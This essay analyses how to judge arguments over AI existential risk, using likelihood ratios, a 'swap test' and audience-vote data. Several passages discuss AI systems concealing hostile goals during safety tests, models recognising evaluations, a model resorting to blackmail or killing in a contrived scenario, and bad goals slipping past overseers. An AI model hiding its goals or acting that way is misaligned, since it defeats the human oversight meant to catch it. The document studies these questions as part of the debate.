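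An honest person would bring cookies or make payouts, and so would a patient crook. The two stories have different morals because people already know that coworkers almost never poison each other, while schemes that pay a steady 20% a year often turn out to be frauds. Neither story shows whether an AI is more like the coworker or the scheme. That depends on how training shapes the AI's goals.

The two sides have testable views about how predictably training shapes an AI's values. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people who love ice cream, a taste that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, while *gradient descent*, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection. They think it works more like upbringing, in which children from a culture where everyone condemns lending at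 interest will reliably come to condemn it too. S.K. objects that people also condemn extramarital sex but have it anyway. Another reader points out that gradient descent adjusts all those connections by a rule simple enough to fit into DNA, so developers may have less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

Researchers could test this by training systems to be honest in one setting and measuring their honesty in very different ones. Most of the honesty should carry over if Barnett and colleagues are right, but it should often break down if Yudkowsky and Soares are. The best answer to the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory has no consequences for present systems is that it can be tested this way, though its supporters would have to accept the result.

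### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has answered the demand for earlier predictions by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone runs blindly towards a cliff. An observer who doesn't know the runner's speed can't say whether he will be alive in five seconds, but that uncertainty is no reason to think he won't fall if he runs off the edge.

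Barnett calls the answer a cop-out because forecasts usually get harder as they reach further ahead. Other critics add that a good theory of the endpoint usually predicts something about the path. A climate model that covers 2100 also gives temperatures for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. Physicists are sure about the atom only because they have timed the decay of many others like it, and nobody has comparable observations of superintelligence.

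Advocates often return to the chess comparison, in which people can foresee the winner but not the moves. Barnett replies that this assumes that one side has to lose, that all the people are on one side and all the AI systems on the other, and that the AI wants to win. An advocate who uses the example should defend each assumption or explain why the conclusion doesn't need it.

An advocate can therefore say "endpoints are easier" when asked for dates or the order of events, but should still make some predictions, because the reasons for expecting the endpoint usually apply to weaker systems too. One reader of the Mechanize essay answers that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. He says that if he can think of a deceptive strategy that current models are too weak to use, that is enough to worry about stronger ones. It is a reason for concern, but it takes evidence,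 not just logic, to tell whether a stronger system would *want* to use the strategy.

Some dangers have few early signs, and a 5% estimate of such a danger can be reasonable. It is much more suspicious to claim 99% certainty of a catastrophe without being able to name anything that this rules out beforehand.

### Whether the charge applies equally to both sides

Some advocates reply that the charge must apply to both sides or to neither, because a test always compares two theories. If both theories predict the same observations, they argue, neither can be tested against the other, so a critic who calls the advocate's theory unfalsifiable is saying the same about their own.

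One advocate illustrates this with a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. If one person predicts that the fire will grow and kill the dog, and another predicts that the fire will go out, it is easy to test who is right. But if the second person agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, nothing that happens before the end can show who is right. Similarly, the advocate says that people once insisted that AI with general abilities wasn't coming, and now that they accept it is, they complain that the rest of the forecast is untestable.

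Other participants in these discussions deny that falsifiability is symmetric. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the claim "Jesus will not come again". If he didn't, neither that claim nor "Jesus will come again" would be refuted, because the believer can go on waiting. Similarly, anyone can look up and refute one of two theories, that the sky is green or that it isn't, but nobody can refute a theory on which it could be either. The advocate answers that a believer must give some chance to a return tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against the belief.

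Both sides are right, because they mean different things. A claim can be open to strict refutation even when its denial isn't. Evidence, however, is symmetric. The likelihood ratio for one theory against another is the reciprocal of the reverse ratio, so evidence that doubles the odds of the first theory relative to the second halves the odds of the second relative to the first.

Suppose that superintelligence exists, and that an advocate expects a 5% chance of extinction each year while a critic expects 0.1%. The advocate gives a year without extinction a probability of 0.95 and the critic gives it 0.999, a ratio of about 0.95. After twenty such years the ratio is about 0.37, so the odds that the advocate is right rather than the critic have fallen by almost two-thirds. Extinction would multiply those odds by 50, but nobody would be alive to observe it.

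The critic's claim that "AI will never kill everyone" is falsifiable, but only by an event that nobody survives. If the advocate predicts extinction by a certain date, anyone alive after that date can refute the prediction.

People have found it hard to identify observations before a catastrophe on which the two sides differ. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes a commenter who tried and failed to arrange a bet with Soares on existential risk. Paul Christiano's attempts to bet with Yudkowsky led to little more than a wager on when AI would solve a mathematics olympiad challenge. These failures show that neither side can simply blame the other for the lack of a test, but not that the two views agree about everything before a catastrophe.

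### What good behaviour is worth

Likelihood ratios can settle much of the argument about well-behaved AI. Suppose a system with dangerous goals would behave well in a given test with probability 0.90, because it usually hides them, and a safe system would do so with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio for danger after a clean test is:

0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947

A reader who starts at 10% should drop to about 9.5%. Many clean tests should lower the estimate much further if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the system is dangerous, the result of one test doesn't make the same result in another more likely.

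| Independent clean tests | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 6.1% | 36.8% |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.05% | 0.4% |

The millions of daily conversations that Barnett and colleagues cite would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent, but most aren't, because a system waiting for a real opportunity has the same reason to wait in every conversation. In the extreme case, a system that passes one test passes them all, so a hundred clean tests have the same ratio as one, 0.947. Tests are closer to independent when they use differently trained models from different companies, or when a system thinks it has a real chance to escape.

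A failure has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or 2, which cancels out about thirteen independent clean tests. This doesn't unfairly favour the advocate, because failures are rarer than clean results. In 100 independent tests, a safe system would fail about five times, giving a combined ratio of about 0.19. A dangerous system would fail about ten times, giving a combined ratio of about 8.

The calculation also limits how advocates can use the six cases. If bad behaviour raises their estimate, good behaviour has to lower it. Before any test, the reader at 10% has a 5.5% chance of seeing a failure, which would raise her estimate to 18.2%, and a 94.5% chance of seeing a clean result, which would lower it to 9.5%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 10%, the same as her starting estimate. An advocate who counts blackmail as a sign of danger, and the absence of blackmail as an equally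 good sign of concealment, has made a mathematical mistake.

If observations of AI have made MIRI's researchers more confident, different observations would have made them less confident. That would mean their view was testable all along, whatever either side says about it. If they instead became more confident through argument alone, they shouldn't cite the behaviour of today's models as support.

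In his dialogue, Yudkowsky uses a coin to show the difference between refuting a theory and weakening it. One person thinks the coin is fair, and another thinks it always lands heads. A single tail would refute the second theory, but no sequence of flips can strictly refute the first. Yudkowsky points out that this is no reason to believe that coins from the street always land heads. Still, ten heads in a row are 1,024 times more probable if the coin always lands heads than if it is fair, so that result should make the first person reconsider even though it doesn't refute their theory.

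### A prediction that could only come true

*The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 post on the blog of what is now MIRI, shows how a claim can be possible to confirm but impossible to refute. A reader later extracted its predictions, including that an AI can make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Williams notes that a mathematician working with an AI model proved the hypothesis in November 2026. That prediction has therefore come true, unless a strict reader insists that the AI do it alone.

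Nothing that happened before November 2026 could have refuted the claim that an AI could prove the hypothesis. Each failure showed only that one particular system couldn't do it, just as a chatbot without charm doesn't show that no AI can be charming. Decades of failure would have made the claim less likely without showing it to be false.

The proof is strong evidence against the view that machines could never do original mathematics, and it supports the premise that AI systems will become extremely powerful. It does little to help decide between MIRI and Mechanize, whose founders also expect extremely capable AI and are trying to build it. It does not support the claim that such systems will destroy humanity.

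The claim that AI can kill everyone has the same form. The fact that current systems can't do it doesn't refute the claim, and full confirmation would come too late to be useful.

### What would refute "iteration will keep AI safe"

Critics should face the same test. Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults they notice. They say OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept patching problems.

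It is hard to say what would refute the claim that companies can fix AI's faults through iteration. Its defenders can count every fixed fault as a success and say that any remaining fault needs more iteration. Only a disaster beyond repair would clearly count against the claim, and by then it would be too late. Barnett and colleagues likewise complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's position is unfalsifiable.

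Yudkowsky is in a similar position on chatbots and psychosis. S.K. quotes him as saying that companies have a decent chance of controlling the problem with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". He can therefore treat continued cases of chatbots driving users to psychosis as a sign of the weirdness, and still say it is there, but hidden, if the cases stop.

Both sides could fix this by explaining how to tell whether a patch has removed a fault or only hidden it. If the fault is gone, the system should also behave well in situations unlike any its developers used to train or test it. Yudkowsky should become less worried if patches usually pass that test, and Barnett and colleagues should become less confident in iteration if patches usually fail it and the fault keeps returning in new forms. Both sides could also set a limit in advance, such as five failed attempts to remove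 a serious fault.

Barnett and colleagues' essay contains one prediction that makes the charge easier to test. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare it to Microsoft, which nobody can switch off but which can't take over the world. They think people should be able to observe and correct problems during this stage. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if people tried to enslave dragons, the dragons would roast them once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can know this, since dragons don't exist.

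It is more useful to ask whether people would notice the problems. S.K. points to the "AI 2027" scenario, in which researchers miss one system's bad goals because they can't read its reasoning. The scenario identifies a way for iteration to fail during a gradual transition, though as fiction it isn't evidence that this will happen. A defender of iteration can respond by saying how developers would detect such goals and what rate of missed problems would be too high.

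### A checklist and the predictions to watch

Before accepting that a position is unfalsifiable, a judge should:

1. ask which of the four complaints the accuser is making, and about which precise claim;
2. name the rival theory, since an observation can count against one rival and not another;
3. ask both sides, before the next result, how probable each outcome is on their view;
4. compare earlier and later texts to see whether anyone has changed the theory, and if so, what new observation the change rules out;
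5. count closely related observations as one;
6. put the same questions to the accuser's own position; and
7. treat a justified charge as a reason for less confidence in the claim, not as proof that it is false.

The strongest predictions on each side are those that could fail while people still have time to respond.

| Who makes it | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as Danaher describes him | A sufficiently clever AI with hostile goals will hide them during tests. | Capable systems that researchers have secretly given bad goals make no attempt to hide them. |
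| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI systems will develop preferences that differ from what their developers intended, however they are trained. | Trained values hold up in very unfamiliar situations, even as systems become more capable. |
| Barnett and colleagues | Training data and goals reliably determine what a system will care about. | Values that look solid in training often break down elsewhere, and better training doesn't help. |
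| Barnett and colleagues | People will be able to correct AI systems during a long middle stage. | Developers repeatedly fail to correct a system that can resist them only in part. |

S.K. thinks the leading models probably already recognise when someone is testing them. That would confirm only part of Bostrom's prediction, because a system can recognise a test without having a bad goal to hide. To check the rest, one team could train a bad goal into a system and ask a second team, which doesn't know the goal, to find it.

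## Checking that both sides meet the same standard

People in this dispute often set a standard for the other side that they don't meet themselves. They may not notice, because each demand sounds reasonable on its own. A judge can check by applying each demand to the side that made it. For example, anyone who asks Yudkowsky and Soares for a prediction that could turn out false before the catastrophe should be ready to offer one of their own.

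### The swap test

To apply the *swap test* to a demand or a dismissal, a judge should:

1. restate it as a general rule, without naming either side;
2. find a claim that its author accepts and that the rule would also count against;
3. ask whether the author would let an opponent use the rule there; and
4. if not, ask what difference between the two cases justifies the exception.

Suppose a critic rejects an advocate's estimate of 20% because nobody can put a number on the future, and later says that the risk is below 1%. That objection applies to both figures. The critic can drop the objection, withdraw the 1% claim or explain why low numbers are easier to justify. The critic's inconsistency doesn't show that 20% is right, since both figures could be guesses.

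Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) gave this fault its usual name. Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, he says that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow isn't the one the rancher bought. Yet when he withdraws his money from the bank, he expects to be treated as the same person who deposited it.

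In another of Alexander's examples, a "Science Czar" rejects a study favouring the minimum wage because its statistical threshold was too lax. He rejects a stricter study because it shows only a correlation, and then a randomised trial because other trials may have gone unpublished. All three objections are reasonable. But he then accepts a statistically insignificant result from six restaurants in Ohio as proof that the minimum wage is bad. His objections alone wouldn't reveal the bias, so a judge has to look at what a person accepts as well as what they reject. Alexander doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who is equally strict about everything.

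Some differences in standards are fair. If twenty studies have found that a remedy doesn't cure cancer, doctors have good reason to be stricter with a new study that finds it does. A company has better access to evidence about its own models, so a critic can ask it for test results that no outsider could supply. But whoever wants to apply a different standard has to show that such a difference in evidence or access exists.

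### Going ahead because nobody knows

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that people have never been good at predicting what a radical new technology will do. For example, nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane under such uncertainty. He replies that people can't avoid upheaval by forgoing AI, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that with AI they at least get its benefits. He also thinks that China may build the technology if America waits, and that no international agreement is realistic. He supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

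Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and considers three candidates, which are that things rarely kill humanity, so AI probably won't; that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possibilities; and that people should treat any unproven danger as zero. He tests the first two on the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There is no record of such visits, and anyone could list dozens of harmless reasons for one, but it would be foolish not to worry. He answers the third by recalling that early in the Covid pandemic, people took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

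Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make AI safe. But he doesn't answer Cowen's point that there is no safe option to return to. Cowen's case for going ahead only requires AI to be better than the alternatives, not harmless, so an advocate of slowing down has to argue that a slowdown is possible and would leave people better off.

Cowen's agnosticism fails the swap test. He writes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and that AI could extend American dominance. These are also predictions about the effects of a radical technology. He also signed a statement, discussed in the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and bring great riches as well as large-scale job losses. If possibilities like these deserve attention without a precise forecast, then the possibility of catastrophe does too.

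Alexander has a similar problem. He objects to dividing the future into a hundred scenarios and giving each 1%, but says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. Applied to three mutually exclusive outcomes, that rule gives a total of 150%, which is impossible. His own estimate of 33% doesn't depend on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

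### Asking for a model

Cowen has also asked advocates for a formal model of how AI is supposed to end the world. In an interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he says that people worried about Covid or climate change can show sceptics a model and let them dispute its assumptions, but that advocates of AI risk haven't produced one in 20 years. That overstates it, because Joseph Carlsmith had published a simple model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps. One reader built another, in which AI systems become better aligned until their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader reports that Cowen agreed it was cool but not evidence.

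Different standards might be fair here, but they would favour the advocates. Epidemiologists have data from past epidemics and climate scientists have well-tested physics, but nobody has either for superintelligence. Another reader called any model of it a "pretense of knowledge". If so, advocates can't reasonably be asked for a model, but they also have less reason to be confident. Cowen gives no model for his own claim that the benefits will outweigh the harms.

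*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* admits that advocates basically ignored Cowen's challenge, and tries to meet it. It starts from a textbook economy in which people trade goods they already own. One trader is a superintelligent AI that can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading begins. Killing them is always at least as good for the AI as trading, because the AI then owns everything.

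The result depends on what the model leaves out. Suppose the AI owns 60 units of goods and people own 40. Killing them gains it 40. But if people could produce things the AI couldn't make for itself, and trading with them gained it 5 units a year, leaving them alive would gain it as much after eight years, and more after that. A reader suggested adding production to the model for this reason. The model also assumes that the AI can kill everyone, which its author accepts is open to dispute. Still, Cowen asked for assumptions he could argue with, and this model provides some. Its author challenges sceptics to show their own models, which is fair to those who say the risk is minimal, but not to those who only doubt the advocates' argument.

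### An argument that rules out too much

A judge can also apply an argument's reasoning to a different subject, instead of switching which side makes the argument. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say how a machine would build one smarter than people, and concludes that "we should not be concerned". Häggström tries her reasoning on other technologies that didn't yet exist.

His best example is the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Nobody yet knew how to build one, so on Hattiangadi's reasoning their warning had no rational basis.

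Häggström's other example, forecasts of economic growth, is weaker. Economists assume that *some* new technology will raise output, as it has for two centuries, but they don't predict a particular machine.

Hattiangadi could also defend a narrower rule, that nobody should be confident about a technology until someone has demonstrated the main process behind it. By August 1939, physicists had split uranium atoms in the laboratory, so this rule would allow the letter to Roosevelt. In 1933, it would have ruled out a confident forecast of atomic bombs, but it wouldn't have justified ignoring Szilard. For AI, the rule raises the question of whether AI systems already do the work that improves AI. Häggström recommends technical papers on that question. Hattiangadi made her case in a short video, so a judge should ask her for a fuller text before deciding she has no better argument.

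### Rival reference classes

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that people use to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. An insurer might use drivers in the same city to estimate the chance that a particular driver will crash. Whoever chooses the class can often determine the estimate.

| Reference class | Who brings it up | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since farming began | Alexander, on Cowen's behalf | Almost no chance of extinction |
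| Species that produced a more intelligent successor | Alexander, in reply | Near-certain extinction |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A contributor to the forum LessWrong | Superintelligence won't transform the world |
| Earlier jumps in growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The economist Robin Hanson | An economy that doubles every week or two |
| The beginnings of life and of human design | Yudkowsky | Far greater change than anyone expects |

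Alexander uses the successor species only to show how easily someone can get the opposite result. Anyone who relied on that example would have to address research attributing most extinctions of early human species to climate change. Another forecaster collected dozens of reference classes and got chances of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He accepts that past cases work well for predicting when a student will finish an essay, because there are many similar students. He doesn't think they can end an argument about self-improving AI, which he sees as different from every earlier case. Hanson objects in the comments that he wasn't trying to end the argument. He wants people to check how reliable each side's concepts have been, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".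 This applies the swap test fairly, because a causal story can also rest on a bad comparison.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no useful reference class, and that nobody has a theory from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3%, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, critics can't cite the lower figure as reassurance, and advocates can't cite the higher one as a warning. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends giving probabilities to unique events and says that such probabilities can be useful for policy.

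Advocates sometimes rest very high confidence on a comparison they have chosen. In his essay on the outside view, Yudkowsky says he prefers to avoid analogies and make "weak, vague predictions" from causes. Yet he and Soares make a strong, definite prediction, "everyone dies", and support it with a comparison between training and evolution. If an advocate thinks catastrophe is 99% likely if the comparison holds and 10% likely if it doesn't, they must be over 95% sure that it holds to be 95% sure of catastrophe. An advocate who uses the comparison only to illustrate a separate argument doesn't have this problem, but should be just as confident without the comparison.

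### Sceptics as deniers

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares people who dismiss AI risk to people who deny climate change, and says it is important to call out "AI risk denialism". He had some provocation, and lists dozens of insults from the other side, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "AI weenies". He also makes an important concession, that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

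This concession removes most of the support for the comparison. Climate scientists can point to measured temperatures, while Yampolskiy points mainly to a consensus in the "AI Safety community", which people usually join because they are already worried. He wouldn't be impressed by a consensus among members of sceptics' societies, who he says question everything by profession.

He also discounts the opinions of most AI researchers, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. Under the swap test, the same rule applies to the people advocates rely on most, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and most of the researchers in the survey that Alexander cites. Advocates can discount all of these opinions or none, unless they show that a particular person has since studied the dangers.

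Yampolskiy and his opponents attribute opposite biases to AI researchers. He says that researchers underestimate the danger because their careers depend on AI and because people are naturally optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say that researchers may overestimate it because they chose the field in the belief that AI would change the world. Both explanations are plausible, but each side lists only the biases that help its case.

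Advocates also break the rule when they count a model's bad behaviour as confirmation of the danger but dismiss good behaviour as concealment, which is unfair and also an error in probability. A single case of blackmail does show that a model *can* blackmail someone, and no number of polite conversations shows that it can't. But advocates who dismiss good behaviour because the test was artificial must also accept that Anthropic's invented scenario, in which a model chose to kill someone, shows little about how often models would do so in real life. Likewise, critics who dismiss that scenario as contrived can't consistently cite good behaviour in equally contrived tests.

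### Who pays and who benefits

After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, both camps began asking who was paying the other. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists planned the campaign for a slowdown, using a network of political committees, charities and research groups. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, writes that Coxon feared AI long before he worked for AI companies and chose his moment with the help of an experienced network, though Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

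Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, makes the opposite accusation. He collected over 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned, and many of the accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His evidence supports the claim that people with an interest in avoiding regulation promoted the backlash. But spontaneous anger would also spike after a famous resignation, and some frequent posters had no known industry ties. To show that the two sides are equally guilty, he would have to run the same search on accounts that warn about AI.

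Motive matters most when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a researcher who saw alarming things inside a company would resign with a public warning 30% of the time, and one who saw nothing alarming would do so 5% of the time. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the researcher was already convinced of the danger before joining, the 5% might rise to 20%, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, the resignation is weaker evidence about conditions at Anthropic, even though Coxon was sincere.

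The same reasoning applies to Dario Amodei, who was worried before Anthropic existed. Alexander cites this against the claim that AI companies warn of disaster to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get rivals banned. But it also means that Amodei's warnings today aren't necessarily based on what he has learned from running the company. Alexander's better evidence comes from people with nothing to gain, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. So profit can't explain the concern in general, though a particular company could still exaggerate.

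Some financial interests don't clearly favor one message over another. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's systems. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings. A cynic could say that safety groups exaggerate AI's power, or play down its dangers, to raise the share prices. Because the same motive could explain either message, it is poor evidence that either one is false.

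Other attacks have nothing to do with reliability. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. The foundation would be unlikely to accept an attack on an evaluator for advocating closed borders, and neither opinion changes a test result. The foundation's complaint that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the US government, is more relevant because funders can influence what researchers study. Readers can address that concern by checking METR's methods.

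Disclosure helps readers decide what to check. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of a 2024 article's seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to AI businesses. The article, which called for more evidence before strict regulation, later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Hickman, by contrast, begins her defence of forecasting by saying that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. Her interest doesn't make her argument wrong, just as the five authors' interests don't show that regulators should act on less evidence.

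### How much evidence a law needs

Governments face the same problem when they decide how much evidence to require before regulating AI. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, saying that any approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues object that a high threshold can stop the evidence from appearing. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers if the record might later help someone sue them. Companies therefore have good reason not to produce documents that a government may be waiting for.

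Casper and colleagues also argue that tobacco and oil companies called for more research to delay regulation. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from the AI debate and which from the debates over tobacco and oil. The resemblance is striking, but people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right, as they were when others blamed vaccines for autism. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the same history more carefully. It draws lessons about openness from the tobacco and oil cases, but says it isn't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

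The case for requiring evidence first is partly about freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would place a heavy burden on the people who use them, and a government should be able to explain to those people why it is necessary. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants regulators to find out first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. That comparison is sensible for hacking but much harder to make for a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

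It is possible to require evidence without waiting for harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also counts simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of excessive precaution, who accepts a large margin of safety when an outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. The swap test requires the same margin for any catastrophe that regulation might cause or fail to prevent. Cowen, for instance, thinks AI could help people deal with other existential threats.

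Casper and colleagues suggest that two kinds of AI regulation can justifiably require different standards of evidence. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce rules that produce more evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of powerful models, reporting of serious incidents, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

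This brings them closer to their opponents than the argument suggests. The 2024 article they criticise called for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also say in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help generate evidence, and that expert disagreement can be a reason to generate it faster.

Both sides make claims that fail the swap test. In 2024, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren objected that the California bill put too much emphasis on "hypothetical risks", but they also warned that it "could have unintended consequences" for American competitiveness, which was itself a hypothetical risk. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making companies register their models "practically negligible", since some firms would only do unnecessary paperwork. They don't measure that burden, and they would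 be unlikely to accept the same phrase from a company describing the risks of its model. They answer the fear that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers. That answer also needs evidence, because lawmakers react to scandals and lobbying too.

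## Scoring debates, forecasts and bets

After checking that both sides meet the same standard, a judge still has to assess how the exchange went. People usually ask who won over the audience, whose predictions came true, or who was willing to bet. These methods often give conflicting answers because each measures something different.

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
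| Audience vote before and after | How far the speakers moved the people in the room | Whether the motion is true |
| Long structured discussion | Where two informed groups differ, and what would bring them closer | Which group is right |
| Scored forecasts | Accuracy on questions that already have an answer | Accuracy on a catastrophe that hasn't happened |
| Bets | Which odds a person will accept | How much of that reflects belief and how much reflects the terms |
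| Scoring sheet | How well each side argued | Whether its conclusion is true |

### What an audience vote measures

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asks its audience to vote before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. Before the June 2023 debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion that AI poses an existential threat, 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this 3-point swing as a win for Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who opposed the motion, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still agreed with it.

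The second vote was unreliable. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down and the organisers collected votes by email, and that nobody knows how many people replied. The debate video gave the result as 61% to 39%, which the organisers later changed. Differences in who replied could easily produce a 3-point swing. Suppose nobody changed their mind. If 40% of the motion's supporters and 46% of its opponents replied to the email, the second vote would still be 64% to 36%.

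Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That misreads the figures, because a swing is the difference between the numbers of people who moved in each direction. If 20% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 17% away from it, the swing would still be 3 points, but 37% of the audience would have changed their minds.

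Scoring a debate by the swing in votes favours whichever side starts with fewer votes, since it has more people to win over. Suppose each side at the Munk Debate persuaded exactly 10% of the people who initially opposed it. Support for the motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, falling from 67% to 63.6%. The published result is therefore consistent with both sides being equally persuasive.

An event at Harvard University in March 2026 moved its audience the other way. Nate Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment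 if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A third of the audience raised their estimates and 7% lowered them.

Following individuals in this way is better than comparing two totals because it shows who moved. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Ten experts are too few to show a trend, but the result fits the idea that people move most when an argument is new to them. One of von Wendt's readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points at the Munk Debate, yet he moved towards Yoshua Bengio because he already knew and agreed with what LeCun and Mitchell said.

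Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 comparing two explanations of the survey: that people who changed their estimates tended to raise them, or that they were equally likely to raise or lower them. The ratio is not evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, though a careless reader could take it that way. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a talk urging them to.

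The Munk audience heard two speakers on each side, who partly talked past each other, while the Harvard audience heard one advocate and a moderator. Both results indicate how well the speakers persuaded their audience, but they don't help decide whether the danger is real, because a false claim can persuade people if its defenders present their case better.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

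More time may not be enough to make people converge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither the specialists nor the generalist forecasters had materially moved the other side. Some readers suspected that the two groups hadn't engaged deeply enough or hadn't understood each other.

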